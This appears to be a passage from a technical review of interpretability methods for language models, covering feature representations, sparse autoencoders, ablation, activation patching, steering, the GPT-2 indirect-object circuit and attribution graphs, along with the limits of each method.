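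Whether two directions are at right angles depends on the units of the variables. Suppose an engineer doubles h₂ and halves its weight, so that y = h₁ + h₂′/2, where h₂′ = 2h₂. The output is unchanged for every input, but the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general case for the last step of a language model. Multiplying the final state by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the output weights to compensate, leaves every token's probability unchanged. The model's outputs therefore don't determine which directions are at right angles at that stage. One remedy, from Park and colleagues, is to require that adding a concept's direction leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. This defines the edit by its effects instead of by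 angles, but someone has to know beforehand which concepts are unrelated.

Each kind of variable that researchers use comes with its own convention about what stays fixed:

| Variable | How a researcher changes it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Overwrite one number | Every other neuron |
| Direction or subspace | Move the state within it | Everything at right angles to it |
| Entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | Change one coefficient in a weighted sum | Every other coefficient |
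| Curved feature | Move the state along a curve | Everything outside the subspace that contains the curve |

Neurons allow the most clearly defined edits, but a claim about a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts may explain very little.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for using directions rests largely on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. Every feature lies along a line, and the state is a sum of the few features that are active at the time:

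h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M.

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The number of features, M, can far exceed the number of neurons because the directions only have to be nearly at right angles. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), M can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers must be able to recover each feature with a weighted sum.

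*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Lewis Smith with separating a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. Researchers have found plenty of support for the weak version, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Steering along these directions often changes behaviour as expected.

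Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis depends on the choice of variable. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes of the activations were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, but 99 percent of the time when they classified it as "my piece" or "your piece". The first result alone would look like evidence against the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses with different criteria for when two representations are the same.

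*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, in calendar order. A feature that needs two dimensions isn't always a counterexample, because it may combine two separate features. They therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently (perhaps latitude and longitude) or parts that are never active together (perhaps breeds of dog). A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to at most two values. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B worked out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday, and found evidence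 that the models use it.

Even then, the variable could be a continuous angle or a choice among seven days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. If the angle is what matters, a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday should represent something, perhaps a time of day. Adding a clock time to the prompt did move the state towards a neighbouring day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering the state part of the way to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. An edit of the same size that left the circle, following the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

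Steering around the circle at layer 2 also changed the model's behaviour in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28 the change was smoother, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports smooth changes when steering from one day to another. This is probably because late layers already represent the answer, so a point between two days there mixes two predictions. In the early layers, the seven-valued variable predicts the effects of edits better than the angle does, even though the circle looks continuous on a plot.

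### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that proposes features without being told what they are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations, which in the notation used here are

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

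The first turns a recorded state h into a list f of feature strengths, usually much longer than h. The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The second equation tries to rebuild the state by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its strength. These columns are the dictionary, and each entry is a direction. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many recorded states:

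‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) measures how much activity the description uses, for example as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that activity. A popular variant called TopK drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each input.

Neither term depends on what the network later does with h, so an autoencoder can do well by using regularities in the text that later layers ignore. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square using two of them. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it describes a blue square with a single entry and incurs a smaller penalty. But if later layers use colour and shape separately, this sparser description is the wrong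 one, and it has no entry that a researcher could change to test the effect of colour alone.

### Missing entries and divisible ones

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They measured the similarity of two entries by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted an entry in the larger dictionary as new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller one was 0.7 or less.

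Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 (43 percent) were new, with no counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the experiment, Bussmann and Leask put the share of new features at about a third. When they inserted the larger dictionary's entries into the smaller one, one at a time, 628 of the 657 new entries reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 entries that had a counterpart, 598 increased the error, because the dictionary then included the same information twice. One new entry responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest entries in the smaller dictionary responded to words such as "suggest" and "surely", so the smaller dictionary lacked this feature rather than containing a coarser version of it.

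Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries may be combinations of other directions. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, and it approximated each one as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein combined science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The sums captured about 55 percent of the variation among the original directions. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct entry out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

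This is good evidence that the entries can be divided, but not that the network divides them. A later layer might use the Einstein direction as a whole to recall relativity. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* does not claim to have found the true atoms of the computation, and it acknowledges that "Einstein" may sometimes be a better unit than its parts.

### Whether two training runs agree

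If a dictionary reflects the network, a second autoencoder trained from different random weights should find much the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B were shared across such runs. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 percent of entries when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and training methods. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activity, as the GPT-2 dictionaries were, agree more often than TopK ones.

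Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half of the entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth in 5 percent or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it levelled off.

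Removing stable features also harmed the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Autoencoders trained on a random, untrained GPT-2 produced features that were easy to label but rarely reappeared across runs, so agreement between runs provides information that plausible labels don't.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, span nearly the same subspace in every run, so they are not just noise. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this might happen because several sets of directions can cover a concept equally well if it forms a curve, and each run learns one of those sets. An experiment on artificial data supports this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80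 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with h₁ and s, the runs find nearly the same space but use different axes for it. Replacing everything in the subspace can therefore be the same edit across runs, but the effect of changing a single entry depends on the axes.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one correct dictionary. They assume that every state is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and that every combination of K features occurs, with the features' strengths varying freely. Under a further condition that keeps the directions distinguishable, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the states exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would sometimes need at least 2K features.

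The theorem differs from the example of the nine coloured shapes, in which combined entries gave a sparser description, because it makes a different assumption about strengths. A single "blue square" direction can stand in for "blue" and "square" when their strengths are fixed, but not when they vary independently, because it can reproduce only one ratio between them. Whether a correct dictionary exists may therefore depend on how freely features vary in practice.

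Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 entries. This is strong evidence that larger dictionaries don't just replace broad features with narrower ones. The experiments compared dictionaries and labels without editing the models, so they don't show that the directions affect anything.

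### Two objections to a complete catalogue

In 2024, Smith argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong linear hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has one simple meaning. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would explain everything a network does.

Smith doubted that there is any fact about which concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound". An autoencoder with unlimited room could have a separate entry for every text it had seen, which would not help anyone understand the network. A variable can also be useful without having a meaning that relates to the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but we would learn little about the counter by listing the inputs on which it is high, because understanding it requires knowing what the program uses it for.

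Smith's deepest objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate quantity. A chess program may rank one move above another because it searched two hundred moves ahead. The program stores a number that records which move came out better, but it may not store one for the reason. If a language model had a goal in this sense, a researcher could search every direction without finding a goal feature to switch off, and would be wrong to conclude that the goal was absent.

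Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, has a counterexample that works even if every feature is a direction. He imagines a network that represents a thousand animals by means of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal is a fixed combination of attributes and so has its own direction. With only two attributes, a bear might be

bear = 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness.

When the text mentions a bear, the network's state can be written as 1 × bear or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Including all three terms would count everything twice. Suppose that one part of the network uses the bear direction to look up facts about bears, while another uses size to compute what fits through a door. The first part appears to have fifty connections if we use a dictionary of attributes, and the second appears to have a thousand if we use a dictionary of animals. Giving each description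 half the weight makes the sum correct, but the coefficient for "bear" is then 0.5, while the part that looks up facts reads a value of 1.

Later layers of this network treat the combination of attributes called "bear" specially, so anyone who considers attributes the real units and "bear" only a name for a common combination will struggle to understand those layers. Peng and colleagues' theorem would favour the animals as units, because a typical text mentions one or two of them but uses all fifty attributes. It doesn't settle the matter, because part of the network still works with attributes, and the shortest description of the states need not match every computation that uses them. The example is hypothetical, and how often real networks are like this is an open question.

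### Choosing variables by what they predict

These objections are convincing against the idea that a single list could contain all of a network's real variables. They weaken individual causal claims much less, because those claims don't need such a list. We can justify using a variable if it supports stable predictions. Over a stated range of prompts, setting it to a given value should have the same effect however we set it and whatever the rest of the state contains. The total weight in the lift meets this condition, unlike total cholesterol.

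In the network that opened this section, the sum s passes the test because every way of setting s to 1 gives an output of 1. The output after setting h₁ to 0 depends on h₂, so predicting it requires specifying what happens to h₂ as well. In Bushnaq's network, size passes when the output is whether something fits through a door, but fails when the output is a fact about an animal, because a bear and a walrus could be the same size. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, and a researcher can use whichever one predicts the output in question.

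This standard doesn't require variables to have simple meanings. Smith's counter would pass if changing it from 3 to 8 made the program stop five rounds sooner. The standard is less helpful when knowledge has no variable of its own. A researcher who tests many directions and finds that none controls a goal has not shown that the network lacks that goal.

Agreement between training runs helps in choosing which variables to test, but it can't replace the test. Two autoencoders may find the same direction because both have picked up a regularity in the text, even if no later layer uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to a test by removing features and measuring the effect on the network. But they measured the average damage from removing many features at once, and testing a claim about the Texas feature requires a prediction about a particular answer.

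The standard also needs a limit on how complicated a variable may be. Without one, a variable could be defined as whatever the rest of the network will compute from the current state. Setting that variable would predict the output perfectly without explaining it. Sufficiently flexible nonlinear alignment maps can produce variables with the same flaw in a less obvious form. Requiring variables to be directions or small subspaces rules out most such definitions. This is a good reason to start with linear features even though the strong linear hypothesis is probably false, provided that researchers treat the restriction as their own choice and are prepared to give it up when another variable predicts better, as with the days of the week.

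## Removing, replacing and amplifying activity inside a network

A researcher who has chosen a variable can remove it (ablation), replace it with its value from another run (activation patching) or add more of it (steering). Ablation can show that the variable was necessary for an output, and one form of patching can show that it was sufficient. Steering shows only that the output responds to the edit. All three results depend on the prompts and on the values the researcher puts in.

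### Ablation

Early researchers switched off units at random and found, according to Millière and Buckner, that networks, like brains, usually perform gradually worse as the damage grows. In later experiments, researchers removed chosen parts to find out what those parts did.

To ablate a component with output z, a researcher picks a replacement value z₀, a set of prompts and a measure m, then runs each prompt x with and without replacing z with z₀. The effect is the average of m(x) − m(x | do(z = z₀)) over the prompts.

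If m falls a lot, the component was necessary for that level of performance on those prompts, given that z₀ took its place. If m barely changes, the component was not necessary, but it may still have contributed.

The simplest choice for z₀ is zero. This suits a sparse autoencoder feature, which is zero on most inputs, but later layers may rely on an ordinary neuron's usual value as a constant. Many researchers therefore use the component's average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies among those prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. A third option is to use the component's value on a randomly chosen prompt.

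Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes one answer or the other correct. If the component's value is a on the first prompt and a′ on its partner, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2(c − v) / (a′ − a), where c = (a + a′)/2.

The original value a has a dose of 1, the partner's value a′ has a dose of −1, and the point halfway between them has a dose of 0. Suppose a is 4 and a′ is 2. Setting the component to 3 gives a dose of 0 and removes the difference between the answers. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3. This pushes the component past the value for the opposite answer, by the full distance between a and a′, instead of removing the information about the answer.

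### Patching in two directions

Patching avoids arbitrary replacement values by taking them from a second prompt. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". Call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, and let m be the logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by that of "are". A researcher can then patch in either direction:

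- Noising runs the clean prompt with the component's value from the corrupted run. The effect is [m(clean) − m(patched)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)].
- Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with the component's value from the clean run. The effect is [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)].

If m is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and noising a component lowers m to 1.5, the component accounts for a quarter of the difference. Noising, like ablation, tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the clean answer when everything else comes from the corrupted run.

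Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate each have inputs that are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one input of the OR gate changes nothing, because the other input is still 1, but denoising one input restores the output. With the AND gate, noising one input changes the output to 0, but denoising one input doesn't restore it, because the other input is still 0. Patching one input at a time in only one direction will therefore miss the inputs to one type of gate.

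Neither direction tests what the two prompts have in common. "The manager" and "The managers" both call for a present-tense verb, so a component that makes the network choose the present tense may show no effect, even though the network could not produce "is" without it.

### Steering

The effect of steering the state h along a direction v is

m(x | do(h → h + αv)) − m(x).

If steering along a direction v changes the output, later layers are sensitive to changes in the state along v. The feature may have been absent before the edit, so this result does not show that v contributed to the original output. Steering therefore supports a claim of influence, which is weaker than necessity and different from sufficiency in the sense used for patching.

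*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used steering to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions along which the activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

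To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, they asked the model to choose between the two activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

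The researchers then steered the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as controls. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If these scores follow the usual chess scale, the model would choose a steered activity over an unsteered one that originally had the same score about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". These effects are large, but so were the edits, at half the typical length of the residual stream.

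Across the 35 emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues tested, those that were more active when preference scores were high also tended to raise the scores when added (a correlation of 0.85). This is better evidence than any single steering result because it connects the edits to unedited runs. But the vectors are not 35 independent tests, since they differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and a single pleasantness direction could produce much of the correlation. The edit is also applied to the words describing an activity, so it may change what the model takes the activity to involve as well as how much the model prefers it. The results support a causal role for something like pleasantness more strongly than for bliss or hostility in particular. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model has feelings.

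### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of ablation and patching together. It investigates how GPT-2 small correctly completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every position in the text, each head copies information from selected earlier positions.

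They measured the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for "Mary" to its probability for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35, and the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3 percent of the time.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, but only along the direct route to the model's output. All other heads kept their original values. Patching each of three heads greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.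 Patching two other heads increased the logit difference.

Next they patched the route from each earlier head to the part of the name movers that determines where they look. This revealed four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Repeating the procedure for those four led to heads that respond to a repeated name. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
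|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same, using what the previous token heads have copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | Make the name they attend to less likely |
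| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are gone |

Patching also showed that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, rather than the name itself. Replacing their outputs with values from sentences where the first "John" is in a different position had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using values from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

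Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved this information, which the circuit needs to compute. With only the circuit's 26 heads intact, the model reached 87 percent of its original logit difference. The test left the MLPs in place, so it shows that the 26 heads are nearly sufficient among the attention heads, but not that they could do the task without the MLPs.

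Under this account, the model relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Inserting the same kind of sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

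### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail. Path patching in the damaged model showed that other heads were now writing the correct name. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers."

For example, a network's output might be the sum of two heads: a main head that writes 1, and a backup head that writes 1 only when the main head is inactive. Removing the main head leaves the output at 1, which can mislead an experimenter into concluding that the main head had not contributed to it.

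| Run | Main head | Backup head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output needs at least one of the two heads, and either is enough without the other. Someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The last row also gives the main head's direct effect, which is the drop from 1 to 0. The backup normally writes 0, so removing both heads is the same edit as removing the main head while holding the backup at its normal value. The main head's total effect is zero because the backup makes up for its removal. In GPT-2 small, path patching found the name movers despite the backups because it kept the other heads from responding.

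Wang and colleagues proposed a test for this kind of gap in an explanation. Let C be the proposed circuit, M the whole model, and F the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In the example, a circuit that contains only the main head reproduces the normal output perfectly. But if we remove the main head from both, the circuit gives 0 and the network gives 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

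The 26-head circuit has too many subsets to check them all. It stayed close to the full model when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, from both. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's normal performance, with a gap of about 0.1 instead of 0.46, but did much worse when they removed random sets or whole classes. A circuit can therefore closely reproduce a model's normal behaviour while leaving out heads that matter when others are removed.

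### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to have backup heads because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. A single ablation cannot show whether a backup head switches on only when the main head is removed, as its name suggests, or was responding to the main head all along. In the example, the backup might write 1 only when the main head writes 0, or it might always write 1 minus whatever the main head writes. Both rules give the same table, but they give different results if someone sets the main head to 0.5. Under the first rule, the backup writes 0 and the output falls to 0.5, while under the second it writes 0.5 and the output stays at 1.

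Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 small. They set two of the name movers to a series of doses, between their values on a sentence and on its partner with the names exchanged, and measured how much each later head contributed to the correct answer. For seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit, the contribution was close to a straight line,

contribution = b + γλ,

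and γ was negative in all seven cases. The weaker the name movers' signal, the more these heads supported the answer or the less they opposed it. They include five of the seven backup heads that the edit could reach, and even the third name mover. The other two backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover and was more than twice the other six combined. Much of the apparent backup behavior may therefore come from one head that opposes the predicted name and has less to oppose when the name movers are inactive. The heads' contributions need not add up, so the slopes don't give each head's exact share. The straight line is also an approximation, because the experiment did not rule out other smooth curves. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that backup heads stay idle until the name movers fail, but it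 doesn't explain why training produces heads that work against each other.

Ablation also removed different amounts from different heads. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced each of the two name movers with its average, the typical dose was close to 0 for both. But the dose was above 1 or below −1, outside the range where the straight line applies, for 40 percent of sentence pairs with one head and only 8 percent with the other.

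A second revision concerns how far the circuit generalises to other networks. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a sentence that called for the other name, and counted a success if the model then preferred that name. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time had three heads. Two heads were enough in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point.

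This does not contradict the circuit of 26 heads. The three heads are enough to switch the answer while the rest of the network is running, but the 26 have to compute the answer with all other heads ablated. The number of heads that carry the answer also varies between training runs, which limits what anyone can conclude from one network. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, all produced networks that solved the task 91 to 99 percent of the time. One head carried the answer in two of the runs, two heads did in four, and the other four runs needed at least three. The best single head switched the answer on 99.4 percent of sentence pairs in one run and on 23.6 percent in another.

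Testing claims of sufficiency also takes more prompts than researchers might expect. He and colleagues considered cases where even the best set of a given size fell half a percentage point short of the claimed minimum success rate. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38 percent of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16 percent of the time.

### Causes that single edits miss

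Philosophers discussed backup causes long before anyone found them in a network. In an example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if Suzy had not thrown. This is called preemption, and the main head and its backup are another example. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. In both cases, the bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, so a theory that says an effect could not have happened without its cause would imply that Suzy did not cause the shattering.

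An output can be overdetermined when a later component saturates. Suppose two neurons each write 1, and the component that reads them outputs their sum, capped at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, and removing both gives 0, as with the main head and its backup. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can remove one component while holding the other at its normal value. The output falls to 0 if the other component is a backup that normally writes 0, but stays at 1 if it is a neuron that normally writes 1.

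Mueller thinks preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they already know about and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. He expects a single ablation to reveal the main component. It will if the backup compensates only partly, but if the backup compensates fully, researchers have to block its response first. With overdetermination, there may be no known component to start from, so he recommends searching over sets of components. This soon takes a lot of compute, because the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

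Mueller also recommends activating a component when it is normally inactive, in addition to ablating it when it is active. In the saturating example, adding 1 to either neuron when both are inactive produces the output. This method catches many redundant causes without testing every combination, but it would miss components that only work together, like the inputs of an AND gate. It is unclear how often the problem arises. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he noted that different components' contributions usually add together, so each has some visible effect.

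Dependence is not always transitive. In a chain of causes, C may depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been fine without it. The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the escape, and these two effects cancel out.

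Path patching can separate the routes. A researcher changes what one component sends to a second while leaving the first component's other effects unchanged. In the story, this would mean letting the boulder roll but showing the hiker an empty slope. The hiker would not duck and would die, which reveals the effect of the route through ducking.

This is why a circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output can leave out earlier steps. Mueller discusses a published circuit for how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next number" with nothing leading into it. When he measured effects on that feature's activity instead of on the model's output, he found a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers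 in citations, which probably reflected the texts he used more than the way the model counts. He concludes that researchers should treat each arrow in a circuit as a claim about that step alone, unless everything the first component contributes has to pass through the second.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The proposed chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin needs the same care. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with a prompt ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They first built a replacement model, using the method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the original model's MLPs with a second network of 30 million features, trained to imitate them. They then copied the attention patterns from the original run and added error terms to make up the difference between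 the imitation and the original.

They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one on a given prompt. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are contributions. The researchers removed the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The simplified graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and a second path from "capital" to "say a capital" joined it. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

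A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by editing Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers had chosen the feature groups before running these tests, so they could not pick groups to suit the results. They inhibited a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. This goes further than removing the group and may put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, so the results are weaker evidence that the group is necessary than an ordinary ablation would give.

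In the best-known test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the corresponding California features. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the state features was therefore enough to change the capital, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". The two-step account predicts this result, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain it. The experiment does not measure how much that link normally contributes, because a strong enough edit to the state features could outweigh it.

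The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the edits. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so up to that layer an edit's effects on other features automatically match the graph's direct connections. Only effects beyond that layer can contradict the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are selected successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that such a mechanism exists but doesn't establish how common it is. The later swaps across 50 questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are better evidence of that. In the Dallas prompt, replacing Texas with something other than a US state required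 a stronger edit than replacing it with California.

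## Interventions that put a network in states it never reaches by itself

Strong edits, such as those that inhibited the Dallas features, can set a feature to a value that no ordinary prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some such experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. The output then shows what the network does in that state, but in the states it reaches by itself, the network may do something different or do the same thing through different internal steps.

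Woodward's four conditions do not exclude edits that put a network in states it never reaches by itself, because none of them limits the values a researcher may set. When such an edit changes the answer to a prompt, the claim that it caused the change is therefore true. It is doubtful whether the mechanism reading follows, because that reading concerns how the network computes its ordinary answers.

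Researchers call a state off-distribution if it is unlike any that the network reaches on ordinary inputs. The important questions are how far the edited state lies from natural ones and whether later layers respond to the difference. Merely differing from every natural state is not enough. According to a theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), adding a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces exactly. But this would be true even of a vector too short to affect anything, because prompts can be listed one by one, while possible states form a continuum.

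### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching might seem safe because every value comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues prove that it can still lead outside the natural states. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

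√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 41 percent farther out than any natural state.

For any set of states, patching is guaranteed to stay inside the set only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. If the set is also convex (has no dents or holes), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The condition fails when the value of one neuron limits the value of another. The proof shows that some patches must then leave the natural states, but not that most do. If natural states fill the disc evenly and a researcher picks both runs at random, only about 9 percent of patches leave the disc (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²).

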